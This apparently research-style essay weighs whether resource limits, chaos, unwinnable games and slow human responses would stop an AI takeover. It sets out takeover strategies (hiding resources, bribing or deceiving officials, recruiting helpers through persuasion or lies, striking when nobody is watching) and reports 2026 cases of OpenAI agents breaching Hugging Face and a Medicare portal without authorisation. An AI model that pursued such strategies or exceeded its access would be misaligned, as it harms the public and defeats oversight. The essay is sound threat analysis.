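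The faster way for an AI to gain an industrial base is to let people build it. Binder thinks stopping the build-out would be very hard, because the profits would be enormous and an automated economy could operate almost anywhere. If one state or country refused the robots, another would accept them. He is writing about people who own robots and want to get rich, and they seem likely to agree to the build-out. But they would be agreeing to machines that work for them. An AI with plans of its own would still have to gain control of those machines, possibly against other AIs that guard them.

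### Ore, oil and chips

Growth on this scale would also use up raw materials. As the economy expanded, miners would have to turn to poorer deposits, and Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this would lower the growth rate of 0.79 a year by only about 0.02. Oil is a more serious problem, because building an economy four times as large by today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Industry would then have to run on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants, which would lengthen the doubling time but not stop growth.

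MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a scenario in which industry gets a hundred times today's energy from solar panels covering 2% of the oceans. The panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, but known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones total less than 7 billion. The Earth's crust holds thousands of times more copper than the panels would need, but in rock that contains too little of it to mine today. Better mining could extract some of it, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. Motors wound with aluminium are roughly 1.3 times as large for the same output, which would be acceptable in most factories.

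Substitution has limits. A reader told Binder that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, and electronics require some gold. This is probably only a nuisance, because manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose, but it shows that a metal can be plentiful in the crust and still be too expensive to extract in the amounts used today.

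Computer chips may be harder to replace than any metal. Another reader expected the most advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year, because chip production is very complex and new equipment is slow to arrive. Binder answered that chips are a small part of all the equipment an economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for slow deliveries. He admitted that he had not looked at chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside one of the broader categories in his tables. His calculation also assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computing power as a human brain. He agrees that if it needed a thousand times more, growth could suffer badly until the software improved.

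### What a self-sufficient AI would need

Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed a milestone that combines these questions. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with all their equipment, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At first, such a population might only have to keep its electricity supply running and make its software more efficient. To keep growing, it would need robots that could mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centers and power stations to run them. It would also have to maintain and replace all of this, including the robots. As each source of energy or raw material ran short, it would have to find another, which would eventually require new science.

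Intelligence alone is not enough to make AI self-sufficient. If people still built and repaired power stations by hand when they all died, even a very capable AI might not get robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra still expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate everything they can, and thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Lee thinks robot hands are still far worse than human ones, and that robots break down too often to be worth having in most jobs. He therefore expects companies to prefer simple machines that do 99% of a job, with a person nearby for the remaining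 1%. Those people are spread across the world, because if the supply chain needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn much of it by trial and error. She also thinks that AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but expects it to take decades. Most of their argument is about dates, and only the 10–20% chance Lee gives to "never" is a claim about a cap.

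In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that if people stopped working today, output would fall by 100% in every major sector. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what farmers can grow, but they would sit idle without people. She calls the point when machines can barely manage without people "adequacy", and distinguishes it from "supremacy", when human involvement only hinders them. By the time AI reached supremacy over its entire supply chain, armies would be automated too, and she thinks AI could trivially take over if it wanted to.

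An AI that killed everyone before adequacy would also destroy itself, so one that wanted to survive would have a reason to wait. But Cotra thinks an AI could rule the world before then, while people still did essential physical work for it. Lee agrees that an AI could direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

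How much their refusal would matter depends on how many of them the AI needs. If it needs millions, it has to keep whole societies working, but threats or money might be enough to secure the cooperation of a few hundred. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

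## Limits that more time does not remove

An AI with all the chips, factories and laboratories it could use would still have limits. Ord writes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. He lists six ceilings at which an AI's progress might level off. Two apply to any system that anyone could build. The other four are conditional caps, because they apply only to a particular method or a particular AI.

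| Where progress might stop | Why | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning itself | A perfect reasoner still needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game, and cannot predict some chaotic systems or other agents | Every possible system |
| Reasoning per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star, and reaching others is slow | Every system, at a height that depends on how far it has spread |
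| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Silicon chips |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | Neural networks |
| Training data | Existing data leave out much that people know but never put into words | Systems that learn from those data |
| The starting AI | It may lack some ability that it needs to keep improving | That AI and its successors |

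Ord complains that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the first of these ceilings, and then treat the result as omniscient. He thinks an explosion might stop well below that ceiling, and that two explosions might stop at different levels. A ceiling could prevent a takeover only if it lay below the power needed to overcome governments, armies and companies.

### Limits of today's methods

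Of the limits Ord lists, current algorithms and data probably set the lowest ceilings. Much recent progress came from training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make systems trained this way good at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the result. Running a long conflict against human opponents seems to be such a task, so this ceiling could well be too low for a takeover.

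A limit caused by a shortage of data would last only until somebody found a method that learns more from each example. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how fast each round of driving could expand. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel.

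The human brain shows that limited resources need not keep AI below human level. It does everything people can do on about 20 watts and one lifetime of experience, so a system that can't do as much with at least that much power and experience must be using a worse method. There is no such proof for abilities above human level, and even below it, nobody knows how long it would take to find the better method.

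Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives reasons to expect growth to flatten. One is the history of world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would reach infinity in 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and the projection Thorstad cites flattens at around eleven billion. Thorstad also suspects that some basic processes have little room left to improve. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms for decades, and in simple cases they can prove that no better algorithm exists. For example, finding a name in a sorted list of a million can take 20 comparisons, and no method that works by comparing names can guarantee fewer.

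Thorstad, though, disputes the claim that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He is willing to grant that it may approach human intelligence. It is unclear whether a takeover would require more than human-level intelligence, since an AI at the level of the best humans could run as millions of fast copies. Even if his argument is entirely right, the limit on AI's intelligence could still be high enough to allow a takeover.

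### Energy and matter

Physics sets firmer limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A leading AI chip of 2023 used about 700 watts to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the same electricity could support more than 200,000 times as much computing at the physical minimum. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use even less energy per operation. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that quantum mechanics limits a kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, about 5 × 10³⁵ times the chip's rate.

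Engineers are unlikely to get near Lloyd's figure, but the comparison with human institutions doesn't depend on it. The brains of eight billion people together use about 160 gigawatts, less than 1% of humanity's energy use. Hardware as efficient as a brain could therefore do as much thinking as all of humanity on a small part of today's energy supply.

The supply could also grow a great deal. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people use, so an industry that doubled every year would need about 44 years to use all of it. After that it would have to spread to other stars. Ord calls growth at that stage slow and cubic, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. If the industry spreads at a constant speed, doubling the volume takes another 26 years after the first century and another 260 after the first thousand years. Finite energy and matter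 therefore cap an AI's power, but the cap is too high to affect whether it could defeat people on Earth.

### Prediction in chaotic systems

Some limits on reasoning have nothing to do with resources. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. If a forecaster measures the present with an error e₀, the error after t days is

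e(t) = e₀e^(λt)

where λ sets how fast errors grow. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable maximum E, which happens after

T = (1/λ) ln(E/e₀)

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so the growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day, and that an error of 5 degrees makes the forecast useless.

| Error in the first measurement | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
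| 0.5 degrees | 7 days |
| A thousand times smaller | 27 days |
| A million times smaller | 47 days |
| A billion times smaller | 66 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in the measurements adds 20 days to the forecast, however good they already are. A forecast for a full year would need measurements about 10⁵⁴ times better than those in the first row.

The formula alone implies very slow progress but no cap. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere may be harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Each halving of the initial error then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day and so on, the total gain never exceeds four days. Meteorologists often put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.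 If that limit is real, no amount of intelligence or time could remove it.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees that some barrier of this kind exists but thinks it is unclear whether forecasters are near it. Nobody can predict the weather six months ahead, but six-day forecasts have improved a lot since 1990, and forecasters can say months in advance whether a strong El Niño is likely.

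An AI could also work with short forecasts. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level in unpredictable turbulence because it measures and corrects many times a second. Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan that must run for months without correction, but much less of one if the AI can revise the plan every morning. Governments and armies exercise power even though they cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead either.

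### Games that skill cannot win

Other agents can be harder to predict than the weather, because they can make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will, on average, break even against any opponent. In other games, one side cannot win if the other plays correctly. In one such game, two players start with two piles of seven coins and take turns removing one or more coins from either pile. Whoever takes the last coin wins. The second player can always win by copying each move in the other pile, so a child who knows this trick would beat a superintelligence that had to go first.

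Chess gives some idea of how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, recounts that when a computer first beat the human champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans ahead again. Today's programs can overcome a handicap of about 2.4 pawns against the best humans. A full set of pieces is worth 39 pawns by the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine, so almost thirty years of progress beyond the human champion can make up for losing about 6% of the set's value. Alexander also asked Anthropic's Claude Fable, whose guess was that perfect play could overcome a handicap of at most three to five pawns and that no program could ever give away a queen and still win, though he couldn't follow its reasoning.

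As in chess, greater intelligence can't overcome every disadvantage. An AI with a single rented server and the world's armies against it may be in a lost position. But unlike a chess player, an AI might gain more resources, hide the ones it has, and postpone the conflict for ten years. A lost position in the real world is therefore usually a conditional cap, which lasts only as long as the balance of resources does.

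### Lost records and secrets

If two pasts would have left the same traces, no reasoner can tell which one happened. If a thousand pasts fit the evidence equally well, the best possible guess is right one time in a thousand. More time makes this worse, because traces keep decaying.

People can use the same fact to keep secrets. Suppose a sender scrambles a ten-letter message with a random key of the same length, and both sides burn the key after using it once. All 141 trillion strings of ten letters are equally consistent with the scrambled text, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no computer, however powerful, can break this kind of code.

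In practice, though, it is hard to know that information is gone for good. In 2023, students used machine learning to read words inside a scroll that Vesuvius had turned to charcoal in AD 79. Spies facing an unbreakable code have usually gone after the key or the people who hold it, and an AI could do the same. Lost information would stop an AI only if its plans needed that information, and most plans for gaining power depend more on what is true now than on what happened long ago.

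### Forecasting

None of these limits clearly puts a low ceiling on power. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose a ceiling much closer to current human performance. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think the main human weakness is slowness, which matters in few real tasks. Many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which remains even for the best possible predictor because the outcome is partly random, and they think trained people are already near that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

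The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that an observer in 1980 would have put the ceiling at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later found superforecasters, ordinary people with unusually good records, and then found that teams of them did even better. This is a good argument against treating the current record as the ceiling, though it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. The group concedes that a human-level ceiling is more plausible for forecasting than for most other skills.

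The computer scientist Daniel Reeves thinks there is little room for AI to improve on existing forecasts. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he describes a study he co-wrote on American football, baseball and film revenues. Prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, were barely more accurate than very simple statistical models. He concludes that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain, while nobody does this for elections and wars. On the forecasting site Metaculus, professionals beat blind guessing by about three times as much as the sports markets did.

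Recent results put AI level with the best human forecasters. Metaculus has run repeated contests between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' score against the professionals, where zero is a tie, rose from −20 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that test date from 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute lists it among its own caveats, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where both sides answer the same new questions.

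Parity between AI and human forecasters would fit the ceiling Narayanan and Kapoor propose, but it would also fit steady improvement that later takes AI past human level. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) offers one piece of evidence for a ceiling. The Forecasting Research Institute gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, and by August none of the 527 forecasters it had tested, human or machine, had clearly beaten that price. Either the price leaves out little information that would improve a forecast, or nobody has yet built a system that can find that information.

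The next year or two should help settle this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. In July, the best AI scored roughly 31 and the professionals 36, and AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. If that continues, AI will pass the professionals early in 2027 and reach about 42 by July of that year. If AI's score levels off in the mid-thirties, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about forecasting.

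Alexander also guesses where the ceiling might be by supposing that AI's lead over the best humans will match some earlier advance, such as the gap that opened up in chess. Three such comparisons give scores of 56, 65 and 85. For events that happen and that a market of skilled humans had given a 50% chance, AIs with these scores would on average assign probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62% respectively.

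The value of a small edge depends on how often it can be used. A gambler who wins 54% of even bets is ahead after 1,000 of them about 99% of the time, but his chance of winning any single bet is only four percentage points better than even. One company's founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months, and that it could not do so again because it had already taken the easy money. Better forecasting could help an AI get rich, but it would add little to the odds of one all-or-nothing attempt to seize power.

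### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is thinner. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, says both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the person, out-argued human opponents in most one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already complained that earlier tests put too little at stake, since some only asked people whether they believed a claim and others asked them to give up a £20 bonus. The reply also mentions suicides after long conversations with chatbots. Those people did act against their own interests, but such cases can't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator. Reeves doubts that AI is superhuman at persuasion yet, and he accepts that persuasion, unlike forecasting,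 is a real test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Even if an AI could never be more persuasive than a human, that limit might not prevent a takeover. Humans have used persuasion to start religions, empty bank accounts and bring down governments, and an AI could hold far more conversations than any of them. If an appeal worked on only one listener in 10,000, it would still win 10,000 helpers from 100 million conversations. Most helpers would not have to act against what they saw as their own interests, since the AI could pay them or lie about the purpose of the work. The limit would matter more if the plan depended on a few particular people, such as the officers who control a country's nuclear weapons.

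### Why omnipotence is the wrong standard

To rule, an AI would have to be stronger than its opponents. Knowing what it could never do does little to show whether it would be, unless its opponents can do those things. No government can forecast the weather a year ahead, read a burned letter or win a game that is already lost, but governments rule because nobody inside their borders is strong enough to stop them.

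A ceiling that applies to everyone can still protect people by limiting how far anyone can get ahead. Suppose nobody can score more than 100 at some skill. If people with good tools score 1, an AI could become a hundred times better than they are, but if they already score 90, it could become at most about 11% better. In noughts and crosses, an extreme case, a careful child always draws against a perfect player.

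This seems to be the strongest reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, so the two would never be far apart in ability. For that to hold in a conflict, people would need AI systems that stayed on their side, and they would have to be close to the best possible performance in every skill that could decide the outcome, because an AI might need a large lead in only one. Reeves agrees with them about forecasting but expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things. He compares their test to showing that AI cannot beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

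Narayanan and Kapoor base only part of their case on the limits of intelligence. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits to AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI systems. Such limits could keep AI's power well below the level needed for a takeover, but only as long as people kept them in place.

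## How long a delay must be to change the outcome

Even if nothing caps an AI's power below the level that a takeover requires, shortages and slow experiments may give people time to stop it. They need time to notice the threat, decide what to do and carry it out. A delay helps them if this response time is shorter than the period between the first sign that somebody could notice and the point of no return. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes the point of no return as the time after which nothing people decide makes a practical difference to the outcome.

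Suppose an AI starts with $1 million of its own, and nobody can stop it once it has $10 billion. Its assets must grow 10,000-fold, which takes 13.3 doublings. The first sign appears when it has $100 million, perhaps because a bank starts to ask who owns the accounts. By then 6.6 doublings remain. The defenders have less than seven months to stop it if its assets double every month, and more than six years if they double every year.

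In general, the time available is

window = d × log₂(N/S)

Here d is the doubling time, S is what the AI owns at the first sign, and N is what it owns at the point of no return. In the table, N is fixed at $10 billion, while d and S vary.

| First sign at | Doublings left | Doubling every month | Every six months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 13.3 | 13.3 months | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
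| $10 million | 10.0 | 10 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| $100 million | 6.6 | 6.6 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| $1 billion | 3.3 | 3.3 months | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| $5 billion | 1 | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year |

Detecting the AI when its assets are a tenth as large always adds 3.3 doublings of warning. That is 3.3 years if its assets double yearly but only 3.3 months if they double monthly, so early detection gains the most time when growth is slow. If growth is very fast, even detecting the AI on its first day leaves little more than a year.

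The point of no return is harder to locate than the first sign. Mowshowitz lists it separately from a visible takeover, in which AIs are clearly in charge, and it could come well before that. If the AI has already bribed or deceived everyone who could stop it by the time it has $2.5 billion, the window at monthly doubling shrinks from 6.6 months to 4.6. The point of no return could also come much later. A reader commenting on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a post about technological leads and decisive strategic advantage (DSA), argued that an AI with resources equal to more than half of world output could probably win by military force alone. Reaching that level from $100 million would take about 19 doublings, which is 19 months at monthly doubling or 19 years at yearly doubling. The reader treated this level as an upper bound and expected the point of no return to come some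 time before it.

### Late starts and slow climbs

A delay before the first sign of a threat doesn't give defenders more time to respond after that sign. If a shortage of chips holds the AI's assets at $1 million for five years, and they then double every month, the defenders still have less than seven months once the threat is visible. The five years help only if people use them to prepare for a threat they can't yet see, for example by agreeing who may shut down a data centre, so that they can respond faster when it appears.

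Slower growth gives the defenders more time after the first sign, when they need it. If the assets double every two months instead of every month, the AI reaches $10 billion 13.3 months later, and half of that extra time falls after the first sign. If the AI instead starts 13.3 months late and then doubles its assets monthly, all of the extra time comes before the first sign.

Extra time may also make no difference until there is enough of it. Suppose the defenders need 18 months. With monthly doubling, they have only 6.6 months. If a bottleneck stretches the doubling time to two months, they have 13.3 months, which is still too little. At three months, they have 19.9 months and succeed. Each slowdown adds 6.6 months, but only the second changes the outcome. The defenders need a doubling time of at least about 2.7 months to succeed.

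Real defenders can act in stages, which makes the threshold less sharp. If the AI's assets double every month and defenders freeze 90% of them after four months, the defenders gain the 3.3 months it takes the AI to recover. But the calculation also assumes the AI has to grow in a way that leaves traces. If a single break-in or weapon were enough, defenders might see no sign until it was too late to respond.

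### How long people take to notice

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into other organisations' computers. The records of two of these incidents give unusually exact figures for how long people take to respond.

One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's timeline, in which the attack lasted four and a half days and consisted of about 17,600 actions, one every 22 seconds on average, without any human involvement.

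The attack on Hugging Face took place around the weekend of 11 July. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*), five days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). So Hugging Face noticed the break-in within about five days, but finding out who was responsible took about twice as long.

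A fuller explanation took until 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, when METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Defensive tools can also cause delays. James reports that two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

People took far longer to notice the other incident. In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not reach individual patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The last date in the table comes from the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*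 (2026).

| Event | Date (Australian time) | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |
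| The agency asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 95 |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the agency confirmed the flaw five days later. Those five days included a weekend and about 36 hours when the email sat unread in an inbox that staff checked once a day. The people who could repair the system responded fairly fast once they knew. Almost all of the delay came earlier, because OpenAI first failed to notice what its agent had done and then decided to wait.

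OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to investigate first and give the Australian government a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. If so, noticing a similar breach could now take minutes or hours instead of weeks. Better monitoring is probably the easiest way to shorten response times, since it requires no new factories or laws.

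However, neither incident was a takeover attempt. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face attack, so for weeks nobody had been looking for it. People would presumably react faster to a threat they recognised as serious. But an AI seeking power would have more reason to hide, and it might choose to act when nobody is reading the inbox.

### Deciding what to do

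New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

These reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident. If such a law had covered the Medicare breach, it could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the weeks before OpenAI noticed. The report would also have gone to an American state office, which would have had to pass it on to Australia.

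New government powers take much longer to introduce than reports do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress, each of which would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in one of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would take effect about 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would start in the summer of 2028.

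Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027. If Christiano's timeline is right, a law like the SAFE AI Act would come too late, however well Congress wrote it. It could come in time if shortages of chips or slow laboratory work delayed the danger by two or three years.

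Governments act faster when they already have the authority. On 4 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline was weeks away, but the auditors would then need time to find any problems.

### Carrying it out

Programmers can repair a software flaw in days, but getting everyone to install the repair can take years. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers whose owners had not installed the update. It hit about 150 countries and disabled many computers in British hospitals. In 2021, the programmers who maintain Log4j, a free component of many other programs, released a repair about two weeks after they heard of a serious flaw. A US government review board later warned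 that unrepaired copies might stay in use for a decade or longer.

The defenders' goal determines which of these times matters. They may only have to fix one company's machines to remove an AI from that company's data centre. To stop an AI from copying itself onto computers elsewhere, they would also have to deal with the owners who are slowest to fix their machines.

Physical defences take longer, and the development of COVID-19 vaccines shows why. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine in two days. But nobody received a fully tested vaccine outside a trial until 8 December, 332 days after the sequence came out. That was extremely fast by historical standards. A year later, more than four in ten people in the world had still not had a dose.

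Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of those 332 days, so thinking faster would have saved very little time. Kelly's argument about experiments therefore applies to defenders as well as to an AI, and perhaps more strongly, since an attacker can skip the safety tests that a vaccine needs. If a bottleneck slows both sides equally, it lengthens the window and the response time together and gives the defenders little or no advantage.

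The next table shows how much the AI in the first example would grow during each response.

| Response | Time taken | Growth if assets double monthly | Growth if they double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia reads an email | 36 hours | 3% | 0.3% |
| Reporting deadline in California | 15 days | 1.4-fold | 3% |
| OpenAI records the Medicare breach | up to 54 days | 3.4-fold | 11% |
| Medicare breach to confirmation | 88 days | 7.4-fold | 18% |
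| Virus sequence to first vaccination | 332 days | 1,900-fold | 1.9-fold |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to start | 18 months | 260,000-fold | 2.8-fold |

The AI must grow 100-fold to get from $100 million to $10 billion. If it doubles monthly, the defenders would have time for any one of the first four delays, but they would be far too late if they needed something like a new vaccine or a new regulator. If it doubles yearly, even the slowest response would leave them about five years to spare, though they might not use those years well. If a response needs several of these steps one after another, their times add up.

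These figures also show which bottlenecks would give governments time to pass laws. If Binder is right that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, an AI that had to build its own industry would leave enough time, but one that needed only money and computing power might not.

### Bostrom's three takeoff speeds

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long machine intelligence takes to get from the human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing before "the game is already lost", so their fate would depend on the precautions they had already taken. Every response in the table except reading the email would take longer than most fast takeoffs, and even reading the email would take longer than the fastest ones.

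In a slow takeoff, by contrast, there would be time to pass laws, see how they worked and replace them. The moderate category is less informative because it includes takeoffs of both two months and five years. A two-month takeoff would be over in less time than OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, while five years is enough for several rounds of legislation. Anyone who predicts a moderate takeoff therefore still needs to specify its length.

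Bostrom also gives an equation for the speed, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A bottleneck raises recalcitrance. If the AI supplies all the optimization power, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, with a doubling time proportional to recalcitrance. Tripling recalcitrance would then triple both the doubling time and the window. In the example with an 18-month response, the longer window would be just enough for the response to succeed.

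This equation describes intelligence, but the length of the defenders' window depends on how quickly the AI gains power. An AI could become superintelligent in a week and then need three years to gather machines and materials. People would have most of those three years to respond if they noticed the jump in intelligence, but less time if the AI hid it and they had to wait for signs of its growing power. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense can therefore still leave defenders a long window, if physical bottlenecks slow the AI's rise to power and people detect it early.

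### What a lead over rivals is worth

Companies and countries also compete to develop AI, and one of them, or its AI, might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. The lead it would need depends on how quickly technology is improving.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes a yardstick for this. Take the average pace of progress over the past 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Then suppose that AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, and ask how many years of progress at the old pace they would make in each calendar year. Multiplying a lead by this number shows how much technology it is worth:

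| Years of progress per calendar year | One-month lead | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 10 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| 60 | 5 years | 30 years | 120 years |
| 200 | 17 years | 100 years | 400 years |

If technology advances ten times faster than it used to, a company that is six months ahead has technology its rivals would once have needed five years to match. If it advances two hundred times faster, the company's advantage is like that of a modern army over one from the 1920s. Cotra thinks a country whose six-month lead in AI gave it a lead of centuries in weapons would probably have a decisive strategic advantage.

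These numbers are also why Cotra would welcome a slowdown. She would like the world to have a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before dealing with the technology of 2200. That is still 50 to 100 years of progress per calendar year, so a six-month lead would equal 25 to 50 years of progress. A slowdown that helps society adapt may therefore still leave a dangerous gap between rivals.

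Physical bottlenecks reduce the value of a lead by slowing progress. If the need for experiments and factories limits progress to ten times the old rate instead of two hundred, a six-month lead amounts to five years of technology at the old rate instead of a hundred. Bottlenecks can therefore protect rivals even if they never stop anyone from reaching a given level of technology.

A company's lead also limits how long it can pause for safety without falling behind its rivals. Suppose a company is six months ahead when it finds signs that its AI is deceiving it. If it stops for nine months to investigate, it ends up three months behind, unless its rivals stop as well. Competition can therefore shorten the time available to respond to a danger, even when the danger is years away.

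### Could a slow takeoff still have one winner?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that someone could get far enough ahead to rule the world even if progress takes years and happens in many places. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's prediction of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gives at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

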